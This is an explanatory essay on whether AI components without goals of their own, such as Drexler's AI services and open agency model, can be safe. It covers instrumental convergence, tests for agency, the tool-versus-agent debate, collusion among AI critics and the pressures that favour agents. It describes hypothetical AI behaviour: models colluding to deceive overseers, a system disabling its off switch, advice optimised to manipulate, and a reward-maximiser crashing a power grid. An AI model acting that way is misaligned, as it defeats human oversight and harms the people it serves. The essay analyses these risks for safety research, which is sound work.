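# Can AI components without goals of their own be safe inside larger human-machine systems?

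## Background: components, goals and the systems around them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly used as part of a larger system. A model that predicts, translates or classifies works alongside other programs, employees, managers and rules, and the results depend on all of them. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, think AI should stay in this role, answering questions and performing limited tasks without goals of its own while people and institutions set the aims. Their critics reply that such components become goal-directed once people connect them to tools, memory and each other, or that the whole system can come to pursue something nobody chose.

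Suppose a shop uses a forecasting program to predict how many units of a product it will sell next week, and stocks exactly that number. At the end of each week, it retrains the forecaster on its recorded sales. Customers would buy 100 units a week if the shop never ran out, but the first forecast is 80. The shop stocks 80, sells 80 and turns away customers who would have bought another 20. Because the record contains only the 80 sales, retraining confirms the forecast, and the shop orders 80 every week until somebody intervenes.

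Weekly sales are min(F, D), where F is the forecast and D is demand, so a forecaster that learns to repeat the latest sales figure will forecast min(F, D) for the next week. If demand is 100, any forecast from 0 to 100 repeats itself, while a forecast of 120 drops to 100 the next week. The arrangement therefore corrects forecasts that are too high but preserves those that are too low. If demand dips to 70 for a single week, the forecast falls to 70 and stays there after demand recovers. Training on an average of several weeks' sales makes the fall smaller, but the average cannot exceed the best week in the record, and stock limits each week's sales.

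A manager who checks the forecaster's accuracy will find it perfect. The shop stays at 80 units, although no part of it has that goal. The forecaster fits a number to a record, the ordering program copies the number into an order, and the owner would gladly sell 100. Stocking 130 units for one week would reveal the true demand, as would counting the customers who leave empty-handed, but both require changes outside the forecaster.

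The forecaster is a *component*, an AI model or program that does one part of the work of a larger system of people, software and institutions. Predicting one product's sales for one week is a *bounded task*, one limited in scope, time and resources. An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects them to cause. The owner is an agent, and if she orders 130 units to find out how many would sell, she chooses the order for its expected effect. Her wish to keep the shop in business is an *intrinsic goal*, an outcome that a system itself pursues across situations. It guides her prices and opening hours as well as her orders, whereas the forecaster completes the task it is given.

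Ordinary software has to call the forecaster every Sunday, give it the sales record and send the order to the wholesaler. When the component is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, this surrounding software is called a *scaffold*. It calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The forecast affects what the shop stocks, the stock affects what it sells, and the sales become training data for the forecaster. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a component's outputs change the world and the changed world supplies its later input or training data.

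### Why goals matter

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic starts from goals. Its central premise is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) lead the agent to the same subgoals, such as survival and resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) set out this premise in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of such arguments.

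An agent with more money, knowledge and lasting influence can usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are. A system with the goal of proving theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. It also can't prove anything after someone switches it off, so staying in operation serves its goal. The same reasoning applies to other goals, so designers who choose very different goals may end up with systems that share subgoals such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. A system capable enough to act on these subgoals competes with people, who need the same resources and may want to switch it off.

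The thesis has exceptions and critics. Money is of little use to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Salib that self-improvement may not be a convergent subgoal, because an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so have reason not to create one. Gallow examines the proposed subgoals individually and finds that only some are convergent. His negative results assume that the AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Goertzel objects to this framing and argues that the trends should be judged by the goals real systems will have, given human intentions and training methods. A system may also never represent or act on a subgoal that would be useful to it.

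All of this assumes that the system already has goals. Bales and colleagues say this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. In its favour, they cite Carlsmith, who argues that systems with goals are well suited to complex real-world tasks, so designers may build goals in deliberately or training may produce them without anyone intending it. Against it, they cite Drexler (2019), who argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI can take the form of services without such goals. If he is right, advanced AI need not meet the argument's starting assumption. The shop's forecaster, for example, has no final goal that money or survival could serve, and becoming more accurate would not by itself give it one.

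### Two tests for agency

It is hard to tell whether a component has goals by inspecting it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed looking at how its behaviour can be predicted. He distinguished three stances that an observer can take towards a system, and *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, illustrates each. People take the physical stance towards the weather, treating it as matter that obeys the laws of physics. They take the design stance towards a computer, treating it as something built to perform certain functions. The *intentional stance* treats a system as rational and as having beliefs relevant to its goals. On Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and no further fact about its interior is needed.

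We can easily say that a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter standard for attributing goals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. Explaining the behaviour by what the animal wants unites facts that would otherwise stay separate. Saying that a thermostat wants something adds nothing, because one simple mechanism already explains every case.

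The forecaster also fails Bennett's standard. Saying that it "wants to be accurate and believes that next week will resemble last week" only restates the rule min(F, D) at greater length. The description is also misleading, because anyone who wanted to know the demand would at some point ask for a fuller shelf, and the forecaster never does.

A language model in a scaffold is a harder case. Suppose someone asks it to repair a faulty program. It reads the error message, edits a file, runs the tests and, when they fail, tries a different edit. An observer who assumes that it is trying to make the tests pass can predict much of this, including steps that depend on errors nobody anticipated. No short mechanical description allows the same predictions. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* even calls this stance the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of language models. The stance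 is useful but incomplete for questions of safety, because a description that fits observed behaviour may fail in the unfamiliar conditions that people worry about.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on intervention, in which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces a result efficiently, but not because of that result, since the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

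Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities of success swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and again its choice should change.

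A refinement of the procedure distinguishes an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. If that connection is removed, changes to the ice no longer affect its choice. Changes to the cheese affect its choice even when the cheese has no further consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, a series of such experiments identifies which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

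A thermostat by itself fails the test. If its heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. They say that a finished policy that no longer learns is in general not an agent, though the training process that produced it is. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

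Suppose the shop's owner doubles every forecast when she places the order. A forecaster that no longer learns still predicts 80. With retraining, the shop stocks 160 and sells 100, so the next forecast is 100. The forecaster and its training process therefore adapt to a change in what forecasts do, and they pass the test if it is taken literally. But they adapt towards matching the sales record. They do not resist when the owner's new rule moves the shop off 80, so they are not steering towards low sales.

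The result would be different if the shop chose forecasters by their success in use, trying several in turn and keeping the one with the smallest error. If demand varies between 60 and 140, a forecaster that always predicts 60 is never wrong, because the shop stocks 60 and always sells out. One that always predicts 100 is wrong in every week when demand falls below 100. Selection then favours low forecasts because they limit how much the shop can sell, although each forecaster is as simple as before.

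Whether a language model passes the test for being an agent depends on what counts as its policy. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. If the weights are the policy, the model resembles the finished policy, which fails the test. But an engineer might alter the scaffold's command for archiving files so that it deletes them instead. If an error message or a line in the instructions reveals the change, a competent model can stop using the command while its weights stay the same. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences, and a language model can be told in the same way. The model can therefore count as an agent if its policy is taken to be its course of action within one session.

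*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a matter of degree. Functional agency requires a system to act toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. In the paper's comparison of example systems, a thermostat has no outcome model and does not adapt. A language model adapts to its context but has only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas an autonomous car has a model of what steering and braking do. Tools narrow the difference because their results give the language model information about the effects of its actions. Functional agency concerns only the choice of means, so a system can have a good deal of it while someone else sets the objective. A language model in a scaffold may therefore be an agent for the length of a task without having any intrinsic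 goal.

The causal test has limits that matter especially for human-machine systems. Its result depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires a clear way to measure and change each one, which is easier in a simulation than in a company. When a human and a robot share one objective, the test wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a comment under Kenton's forum post that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost beside the point. The test is valuable even where nobody can run it, because it prompts people to specify whether the system they mean includes its training process and its scaffold.

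### Oracles and tools

The idea of an AI that only informs people is older than the causal test. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the *oracle AI*, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They criticised various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the theory of safe, or "Friendly", AI. In the part reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accuses the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, his example of a tool, scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the user, who may follow the route, ignore it or change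 the settings.

He described tools and agents as following two different sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise a given parameter, based on the available data. An agent then takes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. *Tools versus agents* illustrates this with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A tool would show both plans to someone who can reject the first, while an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

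Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and he expected the same of much more capable systems. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, which the discussions he had read treated as an agent locked in a box, with a drive of its own that its makers had to contain or design with great care. A tool had no such drive. It could recommend collecting more data without collecting it, and a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

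Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimisation process is dangerous even if it only "wants to answer questions". In his reply to Karnofsky later in 2012, he denied that the tool was an obvious solution that the institute had been negligent not to discuss. He argued that building one safely would take much the same specialist skills as building a safe agent, and that the design had hidden dangers of its own. No system can list all possible actions in a general problem, so a planner has to search selectively and invent candidates. Its best plan may rest on calculations that no person can follow. A chess program asked to justify a move could offer only a tree of billions of positions, so someone must decide what counts as a good explanation. If the program picks its explanations by their effect on the reader's beliefs,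 it is choosing outputs for their consequences. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost.

He also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without it, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could read them.

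The objection about explanations is strong when a program optimises the explanation as well as the plan, but weak against Google Maps, which follows fixed display rules and lets the user inspect the route. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far Google Maps can serve as a model for later systems whose plans are too complicated to check. That depends on how people build those systems, not on whether they call them tools.

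### Three objections

One objection is that people will turn the component into an agent. Karnofsky granted that they might build agents to gain power over competitors, which he saw as a problem for security measures. Readers of his text replied that anyone with a powerful tool has most of what an agent requires, and that demand for agents will be strong. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, develops a related case. In the shop, the owner would turn a harmless forecaster into an agent by giving it a budget, permission to order and instructions to raise profits.

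Agency might also arise from how parts interact, without anyone deciding to add it. *Effective agency* is goal-directed behaviour shown by a system as a whole, whether or not any part of it has a goal. Some philosophers attribute something similar to organised groups such as companies. Kenton and colleagues give a technical example from reinforcement learning, a common design in which a critic estimates the reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accurate estimates and the actor's is a high rating. The critic shows no incentive to influence the reward it predicts when analysed alone, but the pair modelled as one system has an incentive to influence both the reward and the state of the world that produces it. Certifying each part separately would miss this incentive.

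The shop whose sales stay at 80 illustrates a different failure. It behaves as if someone had told it to keep sales there, although nobody intended that objective and none of its components selects actions to reach it. On a reasonable reading, neither does the shop as a whole. A search for hidden goals would find none, because the result comes from the ordering rule and a gap in the records. Sales would rise with a different ordering rule or a count of the customers who found the shelf empty, but not with tighter limits on the forecaster.

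## The case that components need no goals

The shop's forecaster lacks goals partly because it is so simple. Eric Drexler thinks a component far more capable than any person can also lack them. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, challenges the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with plans for the world. He instead proposes a model he calls comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of services such as translation, design, forecasting and the development of new services. A collection that covered nearly every task people want done would amount to general intelligence, even if no program in it had a purpose beyond its own job.

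Drexler's standard example is machine translation. A translator takes in one string of text and returns another. To do this superbly, it would need to know a lot about law, chemistry, sport and human motives, because people write about all of these. He points to Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017, which learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled twelve language pairs with no more weights than the version for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns in it, whichever language they came from. The system had learned something like knowledge of meaning, but its task was still to turn one text into another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog review of Drexler's report, describes a hypothetical superintelligent Google Translate that can manage complicated puns in hundreds of languages and is still just a translation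 app.

### The argument in five steps

In section 19.6 Drexler claims that practical tasks are bounded or can easily be made so. Translating a document, for example, ends when the translation is finished. He divides an apparently open-ended task, running a translation service for ten years, into smaller jobs that each have a budget and a deadline: asking customers what they need, choosing a system, supplying it with computing power, monitoring quality and developing the next version. He finds it difficult to name a bounded human goal that people could pursue more easily in some other way. The argument's weak point is repetition, because each of the shop's forecasts was also a bounded task, yet the weekly cycle still held sales at 80.

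The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a very intelligent system may have terrible goals. In Section 19.2, Drexler infers from it that a superintelligent system can also work on something as small as one paragraph of Portuguese.

Such a system would have no use for the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. Drexler notes in section 19.4 that Bostrom's argument applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. A system whose whole task is to translate the sentence in front of it gains nothing from owning more computers next year. But a narrow subject alone doesn't make a task safe in this way. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify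 converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The task "choose a move within three minutes on this computer" would not justify this, because it also limits time and resources.

In section 8, Drexler argues that stronger optimisation also narrows a system, just as a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers. He is replying to the many writers on AI risk who assume that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous, and he writes that optimised components will have no spare time to think about world domination. To see how this would work, suppose developers score each version of a component by Q − cR, where Q is the quality of its work, R is the computing power it uses and c is the weight they give to computing power. An ability that adds q to the quality and needs r of computing power is worth keeping only if q is greater than cr. Skill at planning vehicle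 routes adds nothing to a translator's quality, so q is zero and any positive c is a reason to remove it. The weight need not reflect the cost of electricity. In section 8.5, Drexler suggests setting it to shape the system, and also penalising side effects that people care about.

Developers can also withhold information. A component can't use facts that never reached it in training or operation, or pass them on to other components, unless it can infer them. Drexler considers this control important because it works on neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

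The last step, in section 6, concerns the collection as a whole. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a score to each possible outcome. Drexler argues that this doesn't imply that every sufficiently rational system will be a single-minded maximiser, because the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once. A fixed translator can't violate them, however much it knows.

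A group of rational agents need not maximise anything. Three reviewing programs might choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Drexler adds that a client of several services can ask one provider to criticise a competitor's answer, which would be pointless if the providers were one agent.

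This step refutes the claim that a collection of capable services *must* act as one maximiser, but some collections still might. For example, a company that connects its forecasting, pricing and advertising programs to one profit target has given them a common score. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a single, dangerous agent, but argues that they don't have to and would lose little by not doing so.

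### Tendencies without a will

Whole industries tend to preserve themselves and accumulate resources, and Drexler expects the same of a large system of AI services. He borrows the botanical word *tropism*, a plant's growth towards or away from something such as light, for system-wide tendencies that arise from local incentives without a plan. In section 19.7 he finds a tropism for each of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, although missiles don't. People keep software they find valuable. Security programs protect other programs from tampering, and competition between firms improves both computers and AI. Services acquire resources by earning them, or occasionally by theft or fraud.

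In section 19.8, Drexler denies that these tropisms add up to a will. Neither an ecosystem nor an economy contains anything that pictures a future and selects the steps towards it, though it might be useful to say that they "want" to grow. He accuses people who move from tropisms to a will of defending a modest claim and then using a much bolder one. He also considers it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue these subgoals, since only an agent would act for that reason.

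The difference matters when somebody tries to stop the tendency. A translation program might stay in use for years because its customers' archives open only in its file format. If a regulator makes the format public, the program loses that protection and does nothing in response. A program that wanted to survive would look for another way to make itself indispensable. The company that sells the program may do that, for instance by lobbying against the rule, and people are then planning to preserve the tendency. Drexler's distinction is sound as a description of the software but less reassuring about systems that include companies and governments, which can deliberately defend a tropism once they profit from it.

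### Preventing collusion

People may be unable to check the work of a component much more capable than they are, but they could ask other components to check it. The risk is that the components will cooperate to deceive people. In section 20, Drexler assumes for the sake of argument that some components might have reasons to do this, and he identifies five conditions that disrupt collusion. He argues that ordinary good engineering already tends to produce these conditions.

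| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Engineering practice that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few actors | many actors | asking several systems for proposals |
| Defectors | a plot that can survive them | a plot that one defector can ruin | using several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | shared histories and objectives | different histories and opposed objectives | setting critics against proposers |
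| Decisions | repeated decisions that everyone can observe | single decisions, mostly unobserved | running fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems |
| Information | common knowledge of the situation | partial knowledge | giving each system only what its task requires |

Partners who remember each other and will meet again can return favours and punish betrayal. A component that starts afresh with every problem can do neither. A fixed program also can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another program's purpose.

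The value of many critics depends on how different they are. If each of ten critics independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a certain flaw, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent. If the ten are identical copies that read the same material and react in the same way, that probability rises to 70 per cent, because whenever one misses the flaw, they all do. A shared blind spot is enough to cause this, even if the critics don't conspire.

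Drexler also considers a worst case, in which superintelligent components deduce that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that they would also deduce that many of the others are unlike them, that some serve as judges or competitors, and that deception would be too risky. This reply again depends on the components actually being different. When Nate Soares, a critic of the services model, objected that one of the parts would contain the whole safety problem, Drexler answered that the case against collusion does not rely on assuming that intelligence must be limited.

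Drexler is more cautious about what the parts may do together by accident. In section 14.8 he concedes that coupled services could develop unintended and potentially risky agent-like behaviour. Evolution, after all, produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he asks for research on how to design stable collections of services and on what an accidental agent would look like. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, giving researchers experience with them before the systems become very powerful. That experience would help only if the early, minor failures resemble the later, serious ones.

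Some of Drexler's examples show how easily a task can lose its bounds. The developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot, trained it to offer supportive relationships and to make conversations as long as possible. Although each conversation ends, the objective sets no limit on length. In section 18.9 Drexler imagines a program that learns from rewards, has full access to the internet and aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. The argument about bounded tasks does not apply here, because nobody has bounded the task.

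### What language models changed

A month after the 2019 report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. GPT-2's successors can use the same weights to translate a travel guide, plan a route through the places in it and write software to book the trains. Section 8 of the report had predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

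The scoring formula helps to explain what went wrong. It removes an ability that contributes nothing to the task. But translating a travel guide well requires knowledge of distances, timetables and what travellers want, and so does planning a journey. Once a model has learned this for one task, using it for the other costs little extra. A company that needs a thousand tasks done may also find it cheaper to train one general model than a thousand specialists, even if each specialist would be cheaper to run. Pressure to save money can therefore favour general abilities, although it still favours small specialised models for tasks that customers want in enormous volume.

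Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and wrote that these models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he argued that a model with general abilities can still fill a narrow role. Developers adapt a general model to a task by training it further on suitable examples and giving it instructions. He observed that this makes the model perform better and more reliably at lower cost, and he described the resulting focus as flawed but bounded.

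He conceded other points. In 2019 he had argued that a single general system would have to hide an impractical amount of complexity, but he now thought language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He called their effect on section 6 "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act out the worst kinds of agent. Depending on its instructions, the same model might pursue a bounded goal or propose a plan for world conquest. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had expected and that people would probably build them.

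These concessions weaken the most ambitious part of the argument. A translator with no ability to plan can't carry out a plan, whatever text it receives. A language model instructed to translate can plan but normally doesn't. If the document contains an instruction to do something else, the model's safety depends on how reliably its training keeps it translating and on what the surrounding software lets it do.

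The conditions meant to prevent collusion are also harder to meet when a company uses one language model as both proposer and critic, because the two have the same training history. Drexler answered in 2023 that developers can make models differ through further training and instructions, and can leave out memory and communication between models. Leaving those out is a design choice, though it hurts performance on tasks that benefit from memory. Only testing can show whether different instructions make two copies of a model different enough to catch each other's mistakes.

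### The open agency model

Earlier in 2023 Drexler had proposed the *open agency model*, which relies much less on narrow components. In it, some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, people use this advice to choose, separate systems carry out the chosen actions, and monitors check the results. The proposal defines these roles but doesn't specify how capable the systems filling them should be, so a large general model could fill any or all of them. Drexler thinks a single agent suits tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game, where one person makes quick, frequent decisions. For building a factory or developing a drug, he argues that combining planning, decisions, execution and auditing in one opaque process would have major drawbacks and simplify nothing.

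Drexler's 2019 report had already used medicine as a test case. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap human test subjects. Drexler answered in section 28 that medical research consists of many different jobs, which nobody would hand to a single system, and that law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on people.

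A clinical trial shows how the roles would work. A company wants to find out whether its new drug lowers blood pressure by at least 5 points more than a placebo. It gives this question, a budget and some earlier trial plans to several models, which produce twenty designs. Most will be discarded. One design gives half the patients the drug and the other half a placebo for twelve weeks. If individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points, this trial needs about 190 patients in each group (2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 15² / 5²) to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

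The critics receive the design but not the proposing model's reasoning. One calculates that if a fifth of the patients drop out, 152 will remain in each group and the chance of detecting the difference will fall to about 83 per cent. It recommends recruiting 238 per group. Another objects that patients with very high blood pressure would go twelve weeks without treatment, and suggests comparing the new drug with an existing one for those patients. The company's medical director and an ethics committee read the designs and criticisms, reject most of the designs and ask for one to be revised.

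Several programs then run the trial. One writes to possible participants, another randomly assigns them to groups and a third books their appointments. Each has a budget and an end date, and the booking program cannot see the list of who is receiving the drug. A separate monitor compares the recorded blood pressures with the readings stored in the clinics' devices and reports to people who can stop the trial.

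A single agent whose goal was to get the drug approved would have reason to recruit unusually healthy patients and play down side effects, and it would also write the report. No component of the open agency has that goal, and one that acquired it would have to get its work past several others. But the company wants approval. If it keeps using whichever proposers produced successful trials in the past, it will select for trial designs that make its drugs look better than they are, much as the shop could select for low forecasts. Separating the roles protects patients only if the monitors and the ethics committee don't depend on pleasing the company.

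The decision-makers also need honest advice, and Yudkowsky raised the problem of tools that choose explanations for their effect on the reader. In section 25 Drexler distinguishes two ways of optimising advice. Let a be the probability that a client accepts a plan and v the value of the plan if the client carries it out. A system that maximises a × v gains by being persuasive. For a plan worth 10, a plain description that half of clients accept scores 5, and a frightening one that nine in ten accept scores 9. A system that maximises v alone scores 10 with either description, so it gains nothing from the frightening one. This distinction answers Yudkowsky's objection for training, provided that developers can estimate v without relying on how pleased the clients were. It doesn't address market competition after training, which Drexler acknowledges may favour advisers whose messages are appealing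 for bad reasons.

Drexler claims several advantages for this arrangement. People can change a planning model's goals by rewriting its instructions, whereas a single agent might defend its goals against change. An agent's plans may also be hidden inside it, but in an open agency one component has to state the plan clearly enough for others to carry it out. People can reject plans that are poorly explained. They also keep directing and improving the components, so they don't have to choose the right goal on the first attempt.

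A reader of *The open agency model* objected to the claim about changing goals, pointing out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The objection is a good one, because although rewriting an instruction takes a minute, the company in the example may already have hired staff, signed contracts with clinics and promised its investors a result. Drexler shows that the planning models needn't resist a change of goal, but the organisation around them still can.

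*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2024), divides agency into goals, the ability to plan, awareness of the situation and the capacity to act. A person has all four, whereas in the trial, people at the company supply the goals, the proposers plan, the monitors and patient records supply awareness, and the recruitment and booking programs act. A component with no goals of its own may still have any of the other three. A model that plans well, has up-to-date information and can spend money lacks only a goal, and anyone who can write to it can provide one. The same model would be much further from being an agent if it had no access to money or current information.

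### The argument from selection

All these designs assume that a capable system won't have goals of its own. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic reader's guide, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his perspective. Drexler (2025) gives his reasons at length in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*.

Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to preserve itself before it reproduces leaves no descendants. Animals developed all their abilities under this condition, so their intelligence has always come with a drive to survive. AI developers instead adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they keep the designs and training methods that produce useful models. The model's survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler concludes that the default result is *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its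 intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred for usefulness at the expense of their ability to live in the wild.

Drexler notes a complication in this comparison, which he calls the mimicry channel. Language models learn from text by and about people, who want to go on living and often want power, and the models can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts it. Drexler considers this less serious than a drive at the root of the whole system, because a pattern that depends on context is easier to change. He also lists other sources of goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure. He groups these under *contingent agency*, meaning agency that comes from particular choices and conditions rather than from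 intelligence itself.

That distinction is useful for deciding where to intervene, but it doesn't measure the danger. A model that imitates a character afraid of being switched off, and has access to the off switch, could disable it whether or not the fear is foundational. The argument about selection is also weaker after training. Companies keep some systems in service and withdraw others, and over time this favours whatever makes customers reluctant to give them up. Drexler sees the main threat as machines that become extremely good at pleasing people, at the cost of people's judgement and ability to act for themselves. He worries less about machines that compete with people for survival. His example is social media programs that maximise attention, which do harm by succeeding at what people selected them to do.

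His remedy is the open agency under a new name, *structured agency architecture*. The systems that carry out tasks have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". The 2019 argument relied partly on components that couldn't do anything beyond their tasks, whereas this one accepts components that could do almost anything and relies on limits to what they may access and the resources they may use. This fits general-purpose models much better, but it makes safety depend on permissions, budgets and reviews that somebody has to maintain for as long as the system runs.

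In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his recent work, he admits that the original title left out important qualifications. The revised essay includes them, stating that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, that AI development poses serious risks, and that arguments from instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. *The Resource Frame* also claims that people who expect dangerous agency from AI in general have to show that it emerges in every sufficiently capable system, while the other side needs only to show that some designs avoid it.

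This argument correctly rejects the claim that capable AI must become a dangerous agent, but few practical worries depend on a claim that strong. A critic can agree that safe designs exist and still expect strong demand for agents, as Karnofsky's readers did, for example because a single agent reacts faster than a committee. Knowing that a safe design exists is valuable to an engineer who is free to choose it, but predicting what companies and armies will do also requires knowing what they would give up by choosing it.

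## The case that agency returns

Critics of goal-free components expect agents to appear anyway for four main reasons: agents are more useful, divided systems may be unable to match integrated ones, one component may end up with all the dangerous ability, and harmless ways of reasoning may combine into harmful ones. Some critics argue that no system could do the work without becoming an agent, which a single working counterexample would refute. Others argue only that people will have reasons to build agents or that training will tend to produce them. Counterexamples don't remove these pressures, but people can resist them through design, law or custom if they accept the drawbacks.

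### Acting without waiting for people

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more commercially than tool AIs and are also more intelligent. The commercial argument starts from what customers want. A driver who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and an investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit. People settle for advice while machines can't do the whole job.

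People are also slow. Suppose a program takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a manager takes one hour to approve it. Removing the manager cuts the total from ten hours to nine. If the program then becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about five minutes, and the manager's hour makes up 92 per cent of the total. Removing her now makes the process twelve times faster. Branwen's argument relies on this effect, known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law. The slowest step limits how much a company can gain by speeding up the others. As the program improves, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, until a firm might prefer a slightly worse program that doesn't have to wait for approval.

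The people in these systems may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for tactical errors. Later players left most of the play to the program and picked from its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. He saw signs of a similar decline in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots was slowly turning human control into a formality.

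Branwen argues that pressure to adopt agents will bring agency back. He grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop adoption, although he expects the pressure to remain. The disadvantage of resisting it varies enormously. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed, a limit no trading firm could accept. If an ethics committee takes a week to review a drug trial that lasts twelve weeks, abolishing the committee saves one week in thirteen.

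Removing the person also doesn't give the program an intrinsic goal. Someone who had worked in high-frequency trading replied to Branwen that the industry used some of the most autonomous AI in existence, and that firms tightly restricted what it could do. A program that trades a fixed sum until the market closes is an agent because it chooses trades for their expected results, but its task is still bounded. The commercial argument makes it very likely that people will build agents, but it is much weaker evidence about how long those agents will pursue a goal or what they will be free to do to achieve it.

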